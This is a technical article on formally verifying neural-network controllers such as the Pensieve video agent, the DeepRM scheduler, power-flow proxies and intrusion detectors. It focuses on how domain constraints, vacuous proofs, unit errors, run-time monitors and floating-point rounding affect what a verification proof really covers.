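The results for Aurora show the risk of leaving out such states. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so covering 70% of each input's range leaves about 4% of the volume. Within those ranges, Marabou, Gurobi and α,β-CROWN each proved all three properties tested. Over the full ranges, Gurobi found a violation of every property, while the other two solvers ran out of time. An engineer who had entered the 70% ranges as domain constraints would have obtained proofs of all three properties and missed the violations outside those ranges.

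One of the violations in CMARS, the agent that allocates radio capacity, occurs when most features have low values because the mobile network is lightly loaded. A change of 0.001 in the inputs makes the agent allocate 29 units of capacity instead of 3. A query that left out the low end of each range could easily miss this violation.

The network also affects how many queries a solver can answer. Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve, with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters, that earned nearly the same reward. The solver returned about 45% fewer unknown answers for the smaller one. The share of unknowns also varied between stages of training, even with the same network size and input ranges.

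The results also depended on the solver. About 60% of the answered queries about the larger network were answered by only one of the two solvers, compared with about 35% for the smaller network. To measure the effect of a constraint, a researcher therefore has to compare runs with the same weights and the same solver.

### Images and text

In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) enlarged the set of inputs while keeping the network and the solver's answer the same. They verified that a classifier recognises every image in a set as the digit 0. They chose a true property because a solver can stop early when it finds a counterexample, possibly after searching very little of the set.

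Marabou's running time rose much faster than the size of the input set. It timed out at 200 seconds on a set that ERAN, a verifier based on approximate bounds, verified in 20 milliseconds. Abu Zaid and colleagues suspect that Marabou's initial bounds solve most of the problem for a small set but not for a large one. When they increased the number of layers from 1 to 15 instead, the running time rose only linearly.

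The input sets contain images that are typical of a digit according to a generative model. The model can limit a query to the most typical 1% of the distribution. Counterexamples to another property looked like random noise without this restriction and like real digits with it. The restriction helps to find realistic errors, but it isn't a domain constraint, because most handwritten digits lie outside that 1%.

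*NLP Verification* (2024) reports a similar effect for text classifiers. For one that sorts medical queries, ERAN verified 5% of input boxes of size 0.05 and 97.86% of boxes of size 0.005. Verification may fail more often in larger boxes because the approximate bounds are too loose or because the classifier gives different answers within the same box. The percentages don't separate these two causes.

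### Fairness on tabular records

Fairness verification often checks whether a classifier would treat a person differently if only a protected attribute, such as sex, changed. *Fairify* (2022) divides the input domain into parts and calculates tighter neuron bounds in each, so it can remove neurons that are always inactive there and give the solver a smaller network. *FairQuant* (2024) divides the domain only where its first bounds are inconclusive. Both methods split the domain without constraining it, so they still have to check every part.

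*NNV3* (2026) reports results for two networks that classify census records. When only the protected attribute could change, the tool verified 87 to 89% of the records in less than 0.8 seconds each. When the other attributes could also change by up to ε, the verified share fell as ε grew. It fell faster for the smaller network, but the larger one took much longer to verify. ε is part of the definition of fairness here because it determines which people count as similar, so a smaller ε makes the property weaker as well as easier to prove.

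### Electricity grids

Grid operators repeatedly calculate the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading generators or power lines. A neural network can approximate this calculation much faster, and a verifier can find the largest violation of an operating limit in the network's output over a range of demands.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) tested the effect of narrowing these ranges on three test grids. Reducing each input dimension by 0.08 lowered every worst-case result to less than 20% of its original value. The worst cases lay at the boundary of the input domain, so even a small reduction removed them. A bound that is slightly too tight can therefore make a network look much safer than it is. The experiment measured the severity of violations, not verification time.

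*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses demands between 60 and 100% of their nominal values. This range is an operating assumption, because demand can fall below 60%. In the training data, demands at different places tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.75. The verifier receives a separate range for each demand, so it also covers cases where half the demands are at their minimum and half at their maximum. Such cases may be unlikely, but the correlation doesn't rule them out.

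Giraud and colleagues reduced the worst violations without changing the input domain by calculating guaranteed bounds on the violations during training and penalising the network for them. This reduced the worst violations of the generators' power limits by at least 55% for the networks that directly predict generator settings.

### Network intrusion detection

In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (2025), Flood, Casadio and colleagues verified neural networks that label Internet connections as harmless or malicious. The inputs include the size, timing and direction of a connection's first packets.

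Each packet can go in or out, so verifying a property of ten packets for every combination of directions takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks. Flood and colleagues kept only four combinations, which reduced the number of checks to 16. These four cover about 60% of the malicious connections in the training data, so the proofs leave out about 40%. The reduction therefore comes from a choice of scenarios, not from a domain constraint.

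Internet protocol rules could achieve part of this reduction. In the connections that Flood and colleagues define as valid web traffic, the first five packets go out, in, out, out and in. Only the last five directions can vary, so fixing the first five leaves 2⁵ = 32 combinations and excludes no valid connection. The fixed order is still a scenario condition, because an attacker can break the protocol's rules. Flood and colleagues cover such traffic with a separate property.

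A comparison with an older method, BARS, shows the effect of ignoring a real domain constraint. BARS estimates how far an input can move before the label changes. All the features in this system lie between 0 and 1, but BARS mostly moved them below 0. Clipping the values to the valid range left the label unchanged. BARS therefore estimated safe distances well over 1, the full width of the range, and these estimates are of little use for judging the network's robustness.

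Flood and colleagues also spent time outside the solver because of missing constraints. If they did not limit a connection's duration, for example, the verifier could return a counterexample with a negative duration. They inspected the counterexamples, added conditions to exclude impossible ones and reran the queries. Some specifications needed more than 40 rounds. Starting with a complete set of domain constraints could have avoided some of these rounds, but solver times alone would not show the time saved.

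They also verified one property on networks of different sizes. Verification took 41 seconds for the smallest network, which has 43,776 parameters, and 19,708 seconds (about five and a half hours) for the largest, which has 2,842,882. The largest network has 65 times as many parameters as the smallest but took 480 times as long to verify.

### An experiment to measure the speedup

An ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time, could measure the effect of domain constraints directly. For Pensieve, a researcher could keep the weights, scenario, property and solver the same and use five sets of constraints:

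1. A range for each feature that is ten times as wide as the true one
2. The true ranges
3. The true ranges and b + 4r ≤ 192
4. The constraints in set 3 and the six permitted values of the last bitrate
5. The constraints in set 4 and McCormick bounds on throughput times download time

Each set allows only inputs that the previous set also allows, and none excludes an input that can occur. The true ranges need a real source, such as the speed of the device's network card, which limits throughput, or a timeout in the player, which limits download time. The effect of a constraint can depend on which others are present, so the researcher should also remove each constraint individually from set 5.

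The property that 1200 kbps never scores highest is a good first test. Dethise and colleagues proved it with 21 unbounded features, so the query must be UNSAT with all five sets, and any consistent difference in running time would come from the constraints. But the query may be too easy for the constraints to speed it up much, so the experiment also needs harder ones, such as the diffRL queries that timed out at full coverage.

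Because diffRL compares two inputs, the researcher has to decide whether both must satisfy the constraints. Only the original input must satisfy them if s represents a measurement error, but both must if both are supposed to be real states. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) count a pair of records as evidence of unfairness only if both are valid.

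The researcher should group the results by answer before comparing times.

| Without the constraint | With the constraint | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | UNSAT | The times can be compared directly |
| SAT | UNSAT | The constraint removed a spurious counterexample |
| SAT | SAT | The times show how quickly the solver found a violation |
| Unknown | SAT or UNSAT | The constraint helped, and the time limit gives a minimum speedup |
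| SAT or UNSAT | Unknown | The constraint slowed the solver down |
| UNSAT | SAT | The encoding or the solver has an error |

For example, if a query times out at 600 seconds without a constraint and finishes in 60 seconds with it, the speedup is at least tenfold. The last row cannot occur in a correct experiment, because adding a constraint never creates a violation.

When many runs time out, the method of Giraud and colleagues could provide more detail. It uses binary search to prove an upper limit on the violation, and if time runs out, the best limit proved so far is still available. For Pensieve, the researcher could compare how far another bitrate's score might rise above the expected bitrate's score under each set of constraints.

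Two controls would help explain any difference. The first is a redundant constraint such as b ≤ 192, which removes nothing from the true ranges and so shows how much computation an extra inequality adds. The second applies a constraint only after the solver has calculated the neurons' ranges, as Tjeng and colleagues did with their limit on pixel changes. This would show how much of the gain comes from tighter neuron bounds.

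Researchers should record the number of unstable neurons and subproblems as well as total time, since Zhou and colleagues found that fewer subproblems don't always mean a shorter run. They also need to repeat runs, because randomness in the solver can change its running time. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024), another study of electricity grids, ran each query with five random seeds and averaged the times.

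The experiment would be small enough to run on one machine. diffRL has 24 queries for each version of Pensieve, so two versions, two solvers, five sets of constraints and five seeds would require 2,400 runs. At up to 600 seconds each, they would take at most 400 hours, or about 17 days.

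## Checking the constraints and recognising mistakes

A verifier takes every constraint as given, so a false one can make a query faster and its answer wrong. An engineer can look for such mistakes with five checks, in this order:

| Check | Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the solver for any input that meets the constraints and scenario conditions | No such input exists | Conditions that contradict each other |
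| Replay logged states through the constraints | A logged state breaks one | A false constraint or a wrong unit |
| Drop one constraint at a time | UNSAT turns into SAT | The proof depends on that constraint |
| Test each counterexample on the real system | The system cannot reproduce it | A missing constraint or an encoding error |
| Monitor the constraints after deployment | A live input breaks one | A fault, an update or an attack |

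### Vacuous proofs

The expectation of Kazak and colleagues that Pensieve should choose the highest bitrate for the last chunk applies only when the buffer is more than X% full. Suppose an engineer sets X to 90 and enters the number without converting it. If b is the buffer level and r the number of chunks remaining, the query contains

- D(x): 0 ≤ b ≤ 60
- S(x): b ≥ 90 and r = 1, with the conditions on recent chunks.

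The buffer's capacity is 60 seconds, and the 90 is a percentage of that capacity, so the correct bound is b ≥ 54. No buffer level can be both at most 60 and at least 90, so the verifier would return UNSAT for any weights, and even a network that always chose 300 kbps would pass. The mistake would hide the real violations that Kazak and colleagues found.

To detect a vacuous proof, the engineer removes the network and the negated property and uses the solver to look for any input that satisfies D(x) ∧ S(x). If the result is UNSAT, the proof was vacuous. A very short running time is a weaker clue because it can have other causes. Kazak and colleagues' queries about the DeepRM job scheduler took a few seconds on average because they fixed many of the inputs.

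Vacuity is an old problem in model checking, which verifies chip and software designs. The usual example is the requirement that every request eventually receives a reply, which a design meets vacuously if it never sends a request. Vacuity detection replaces part of the requirement's formula and repeats the check. If even the most demanding replacement leaves the result unchanged, that part of the formula did not affect it. Some model checkers also return an "interesting witness", which in this example is a run where a request occurs and receives its reply.

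A second test for neural networks uses the same idea. The engineer keeps the negated property but removes y = N(x), so that the six scores can take any values. If the query is still UNSAT, the proof does not depend on the network's weights. This test catches a property that someone has entered as a constraint. The first test can miss that mistake, because some inputs may well satisfy the property.

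A unit error can also leave some inputs in the query, but the wrong ones. Suppose the buffer holds 60 seconds and the scenario is a buffer 45 to 90% full, which means 27 to 54 seconds. If the engineer enters 45 ≤ b ≤ 90, with b in seconds, the query covers 45 to 60 seconds. A solver might return 50 seconds as an example, which looks reasonable because it is also in the intended range. Computing the lowest and highest value of every feature is safer. With linear constraints, this takes two linear programs per feature, or 50 for Pensieve. The lowest buffer level would be 45 seconds, and the engineer could see that this is 75% of capacity instead of 45%.

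For a query about several decisions, the test has to include the transition relation and as many states as the query. If a run starts with one chunk remaining and the number falls by one each time, the third state would have −1 chunks remaining, so conditions that are satisfiable for one state are contradictory for three.

A proof can pass all these tests and still give little information about the agent. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a network with a constant output trivially satisfies their robustness and monotonicity properties. An engineer can check for a constant output by using the verifier to find out, for each of the six bitrates, whether any permitted input makes the agent choose it.

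### Replaying logged states

The log should record the network's inputs after any rescaling, because a log in everyday units can hide a conversion error. The engineer checks every constraint against every logged state. For example, in a 48-chunk video, the false constraint that all eight past throughputs are positive would fail at seven of the 47 decisions after the first chunk. Failures at the same point in every session suggest a false constraint, while scattered failures suggest faulty measurements.

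A log without failures supports a constraint but doesn't prove it. If a constraint fails with probability p, the chance that n independent states all satisfy it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 independent states without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the constraint fails in less than 0.03% of cases. States from the same session are not independent, so the actual upper limit is higher.

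The engineer should also count the logged states that meet the scenario conditions. With b ≥ 90 the count would be zero. A rare scenario can also give zero, but a zero count is a reason to recheck the units.

If some states meet all the conditions, the engineer can run the agent on them. A violation in any of these states contradicts an UNSAT answer and means that the query, the copy of the network or the solver contains an error.

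### Finding out which constraints a proof needs

An engineer can rerun an UNSAT query without one of its constraints. If the result is still UNSAT, the proof doesn't need that constraint. If the result becomes SAT, the proof does need it, and someone has to be able to justify the constraint. A timeout doesn't show whether the constraint is needed.

Testing constraints by removing them one at a time can mislead when two of them exclude the same inputs. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when the buffer b holds more than 80 seconds, and the scenario has at least 40 chunks remaining (r ≥ 40). The capacity limit b ≤ 60 excludes the misbehaviour, and so does b + 4r ≤ 192, which implies b ≤ 32 in this scenario. Removing either constraint alone leaves the query UNSAT, but removing both makes it SAT.

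If the proof succeeds without a constraint, the engineer should therefore leave it out before testing the next. After one pass, removing any one of the remaining constraints would make the proof fail. The order of testing affects which constraints remain, so it makes sense to try dropping the least certain first. In the example, an engineer who trusts the capacity setting more than the assumed video length would first try dropping b + 4r ≤ 192.

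### Testing a counterexample

The first step is to run the counterexample through the deployed network. In Zangooei and colleagues' queries, for instance, a bitrate's score only has to be at least as high as the others, so an exact tie counts as a violation. The deployed code has to pick one of the tied bitrates and may pick the acceptable one.

Next, the engineer checks the constraints the query left out, such as the relation between throughput, download time and chunk size. The engineer also tries to reach the state in a simulator. Failing to reach the state doesn't prove that it is impossible, so the engineer still needs a reason, such as a line of code that prevents it.

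Finally, the engineer has to find out what the rest of the system does with the agent's decision. In DeepRM, both the inputs and the decisions in the counterexamples raise doubts.

### Which pictures DeepRM can receive

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepRM's input as a set of pictures. For each resource, such as processors or memory, a grid shows the next 20 timesteps as rows and the resource's units as columns. Each scheduled job fills a block of cells in its own colour. Similar grids show the needs of up to ten waiting jobs, and 60 more cells count the jobs behind them. With ten units of each of two resources, the network receives 2 × 11 × 10 × 20 + 60 = 4,460 numbers.

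The network reads each colour as a number, although the colour does not affect the load. Suppose four jobs fill the cluster. Two each use four units of processor and one of memory, and the other two each use one unit of processor and four of memory. If the software had 40 colours, it could give these jobs different colours in 40 × 39 × 38 × 37 = 2,193,360 ways without changing the load.

Kazak and colleagues checked four expectations about DeepRM. A small job needs one unit of each resource for one timestep, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 timesteps.

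| Resources in use | Jobs waiting | Expected decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Five small | Schedule one | Violated |
| None | One large | Schedule it | Proved |
| 100% | Five small | Wait | Violated |
| 100% | Five large | Wait | Violated |

Infinitely many inputs describe a processor that is half in use, so each cell has a lower and an upper bound. Certain values of seemingly irrelevant inputs could reportedly trigger bad decisions even when all the other inputs stayed the same.

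Such a counterexample is spurious if the software could never draw the picture. Separate bounds let every cell take a different value, but in a real picture all the cells of a job have one colour, and the job uses the same number of units in each timestep until it ends. With the four jobs above, the row for the current timestep has 20 cells across both resources but only four colours, so a counterexample with 20 different colours in that row could not come from these jobs. If the software can draw the picture, and recolouring alone changes the decision, the counterexample shows a real defect.

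Two of the violations are less serious because of how the simulator handles decisions. Mao and colleagues report that choosing a job that doesn't fit has the same effect as waiting, because time moves on by one step. A large job needs the whole cluster for all 20 timesteps in the picture, so it can never fit when resources are in use. Choosing a small job may only reserve a later slot, since the simulator books each job for the first timestep with enough room. In a scheduler that tried to start every chosen job immediately, both decisions could matter.

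In the violation with the cluster half empty, five one-step jobs wait, which doesn't match DeepRM's strategy of holding back some jobs to keep room free for short ones. At a load of 110%, Mao and colleagues found that in 23.4% of timesteps DeepRM held back a job that would fit, but jobs of one to three timesteps made up only about 0.5% of those held back.

Even the successful proof may concern a case that never arises. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, jobs lasted at most 15 timesteps and needed at most half of any resource, so the large job falls outside that workload. The instructions for *DeepRM*, a public copy of the code, list the maximum job length and size as launch options. With a limit of 15 timesteps, no 20-step job could appear in the queue.

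An engineer could exclude impossible pictures by using one variable for each job's colour and setting all the job's cells equal to it. However, jobs can occupy the grid in many arrangements, and each arrangement needs its own query or a set of 0/1 indicators. A simpler input avoids this problem. *On the impact of MDP design for Reinforcement Learning agents* (2021) calls the picture wasteful and replaces the cluster's grid with the numbers of used and free processors at each timestep. When half of ten processors are in use, the input is always (5, 5), and "used plus free equals ten" is a linear domain constraint. However, changing the input can affect performance. Mao and colleagues also tried more compact inputs, which did worse for reasons they did not fully understand.

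Colours matter in some schedulers of this kind. *DeepPlace* (2019) gives similar numbers to applications of the same type, so treating its colours as interchangeable would discard information the agent is meant to use.

### Rare and impossible inputs

Zangooei and colleagues suggest that if a counterexample is "deemed uncommon or even represents desired behavior", the engineer can rule it out by refining the bounds. If the system cannot produce the input, a bound that follows from the system excludes only inputs that cannot occur. But if the input is merely uncommon, the proof no longer covers a case that can occur.

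Suppose a counterexample contains a 50-second download, and the engineer adds an upper limit of 45 seconds. This removes every download longer than 45 seconds, not just the one in the counterexample. If one decision in a million involves such a download, a service that streams a million 48-chunk videos a day will have about 47 of them a day. The limit is an operating assumption and has to be stated with the proof.

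Some counterexamples lie well inside every range. Zangooei and colleagues found one for CMARS, the agent that allocates radio capacity, in which queues are about half full and many devices are active. A small change in the inputs cuts the allocation from 9 units to 1. An engineer could not exclude this case by narrowing the ranges without also excluding ordinary operation.

When a counterexample shows desired behaviour, the property is too strict. Zangooei and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets a sending rate from its last k bandwidth measurements, where lower bandwidth should normally lead to a lower rate. If the earlier measurements have risen steadily, they don't want a dip in the newest one to count against the agent. With x₁ as the newest measurement, they exclude these histories by requiring

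xₖ ≥ xₖ₋₁ ∨ … ∨ x₃ ≥ x₂.

For eight measurements, this is an "or" of six comparisons. It belongs among the scenario conditions, because rising histories do occur and the proof does not cover them.

| What the engineer finds | What to change | What a later proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot produce the input | Add the missing domain constraint | Every input that can occur in the scenario |
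| The input is possible but rare | Retrain the agent, or add an operating assumption | Everything after retraining, less with the assumption |
| The agent's decision is acceptable | Correct the property or the scenario | The corrected expectation |
| Other code makes the decision harmless | Include that code in the query | The agent together with that code |

### When a live input breaks a constraint

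A domain constraint describes a system that works as designed. Suppose the device's clock moves back five seconds while a player is timing a two-second download of a 17.2 Mbit chunk. The measured download time is then −3 seconds and the throughput about −5.7 Mbit/s. Their product is still 17.2 Mbit, so checking it against the chunk size would miss the fault, but checking for negative values would find it.

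Software updates can break a constraint on every device at once. If an operator shortens chunks from four seconds to two, the 192-second video has 96 chunks instead of 48. At the start, b + 4r is then 384, twice the old limit.

Whether a constraint holds under attack depends on which numbers the attacker can control. Security researchers distinguish between changing the features directly and changing an object in the world from which software computes them. An attacker who delays Pensieve's packets lengthens the download and lowers the measured throughput, but the product of the two still equals the chunk size. An attacker who controls the player's software can write any pair of numbers, so the constraint no longer holds. Anyone who relies on the constraint in a security proof therefore has to state which attacker they assume.

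A run-time monitor evaluates the constraints on each input just before the network receives it. For Pensieve this takes a few dozen comparisons and multiplications, far less computation than running the network. The monitor needs the same rounding tolerance as the query, or it will report harmless differences. It should check at least the constraints that the proofs depend on. Alarms on one device suggest a fault, while alarms on all devices from a certain date suggest an update. The player must also handle the input that violated a constraint, and there are three main options.

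The player can reject an input that violates a constraint, ignoring the network and using a simple rule instead, such as choosing the lowest bitrate. The proof about the network remains valid for the inputs it still receives, but the rule needs to be checked separately. One negative download time stays in Pensieve's history for eight decisions, so a single clock error would put 32 seconds of video at the lowest bitrate. An attacker could also trigger the rule to reduce picture quality.

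Clamping at a lower limit of zero turns both the negative throughput and the negative download time into zero. In Pensieve's history, two zeros mean that a download hasn't happened yet, but here they would appear in the newest entry, which always describes a completed download. Each feature is within its range, but the combination is impossible. If the proof relied on the relation between the two features, it doesn't apply to this input.

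An engineer can verify the wider domain by removing the constraint from the query, so that the proof also covers inputs that break it. The earlier proof about 1200 kbps, for example, holds even if all 21 unbounded features contain nonsense. But the search may take longer, and some properties make no sense for faulty inputs. It isn't clear, for instance, which bitrate is right after a download time of −3 seconds.

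Trying the wider domain first is reasonable because a proof that succeeds there needs neither a monitor nor a fallback for the constraint. If the proof fails, rejecting an input that violates the constraint is usually safer than clamping it, because clamping makes the player act on a state it did not observe. Clamping suits a single feature whose limit means much the same as any value beyond it, such as throughput with a very high limit.

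### Exact and floating-point arithmetic

Even when every constraint holds, a proof about exact real numbers can miss the effects of rounding in the deployed network's floating-point arithmetic. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. Double precision gives 1, as does single precision if the computer subtracts before it adds 1. The hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together can affect the order of operations.

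In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that correct bounds on a network's exact output do not always contain the output of the deployed network. They also built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and misbehave in others. None of the verifiers they tested covered every possible deployment.

These networks were designed to mislead verifiers, so the result doesn't show that ordinary agents often fail in this way. In an ordinary network, rounding is most likely to matter when two scores are nearly equal. An engineer can guard against this by proving that the expected bitrate's score exceeds every other score by a margin, such as 0.01, and showing separately that rounding cannot change the difference by that much. The second step is essential for a network from an untrusted source, because Szász and colleagues show that the difference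 between the exact and deployed outputs can be arbitrarily large.

They also note that bound propagation does cover the deployed network when the computer always performs the operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. Such a proof is tied to one environment, so it may not hold after the network moves from a processor to a graphics card.

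### What a proof report should state

The report should make clear what the engineer proved and what could invalidate it. It should state each property in full, not just its label. Eliyahu and colleagues, for example, list the requirement about DeepRM's single large job as property 2 but report its proof under property 1. The number alone would mislead a reader, although their description makes clear which property they mean.

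The following invented report concerns a retrained version of Pensieve and the expectation about a full buffer.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Network | Weights file 12; the highest score determines the bitrate |
| Property | 4300 kbps has the highest score |
| Scenario | One chunk remaining; buffer at least 54 seconds; past eight chunks at 4300 kbps, each downloaded in under 4 seconds |
| Example input | A logged state with 57 seconds buffered meets every condition |
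| Constraints the proof needs | Buffer at most 60 seconds, from the player's settings; throughput times download time equals chunk size, from the measurement code |
| Operating assumption | No download takes less than 0.5 seconds |
| Answer | UNSAT for all queries, with the solver's version and settings |
| Arithmetic | Exact in the proof; single precision on a processor in the player |
| Response to a broken constraint | The player chooses the lowest bitrate and logs the input |
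| Reasons to repeat the proof | New weights, a new buffer setting or a different chunk length |

Unfinished queries belong in the report too. For example, Zangooei and colleagues' robustness property for Pensieve holds only if all 12 of its queries are UNSAT. If 11 are proved UNSAT and one times out, the engineer has ruled out 11 kinds of violation but has not proved the property.
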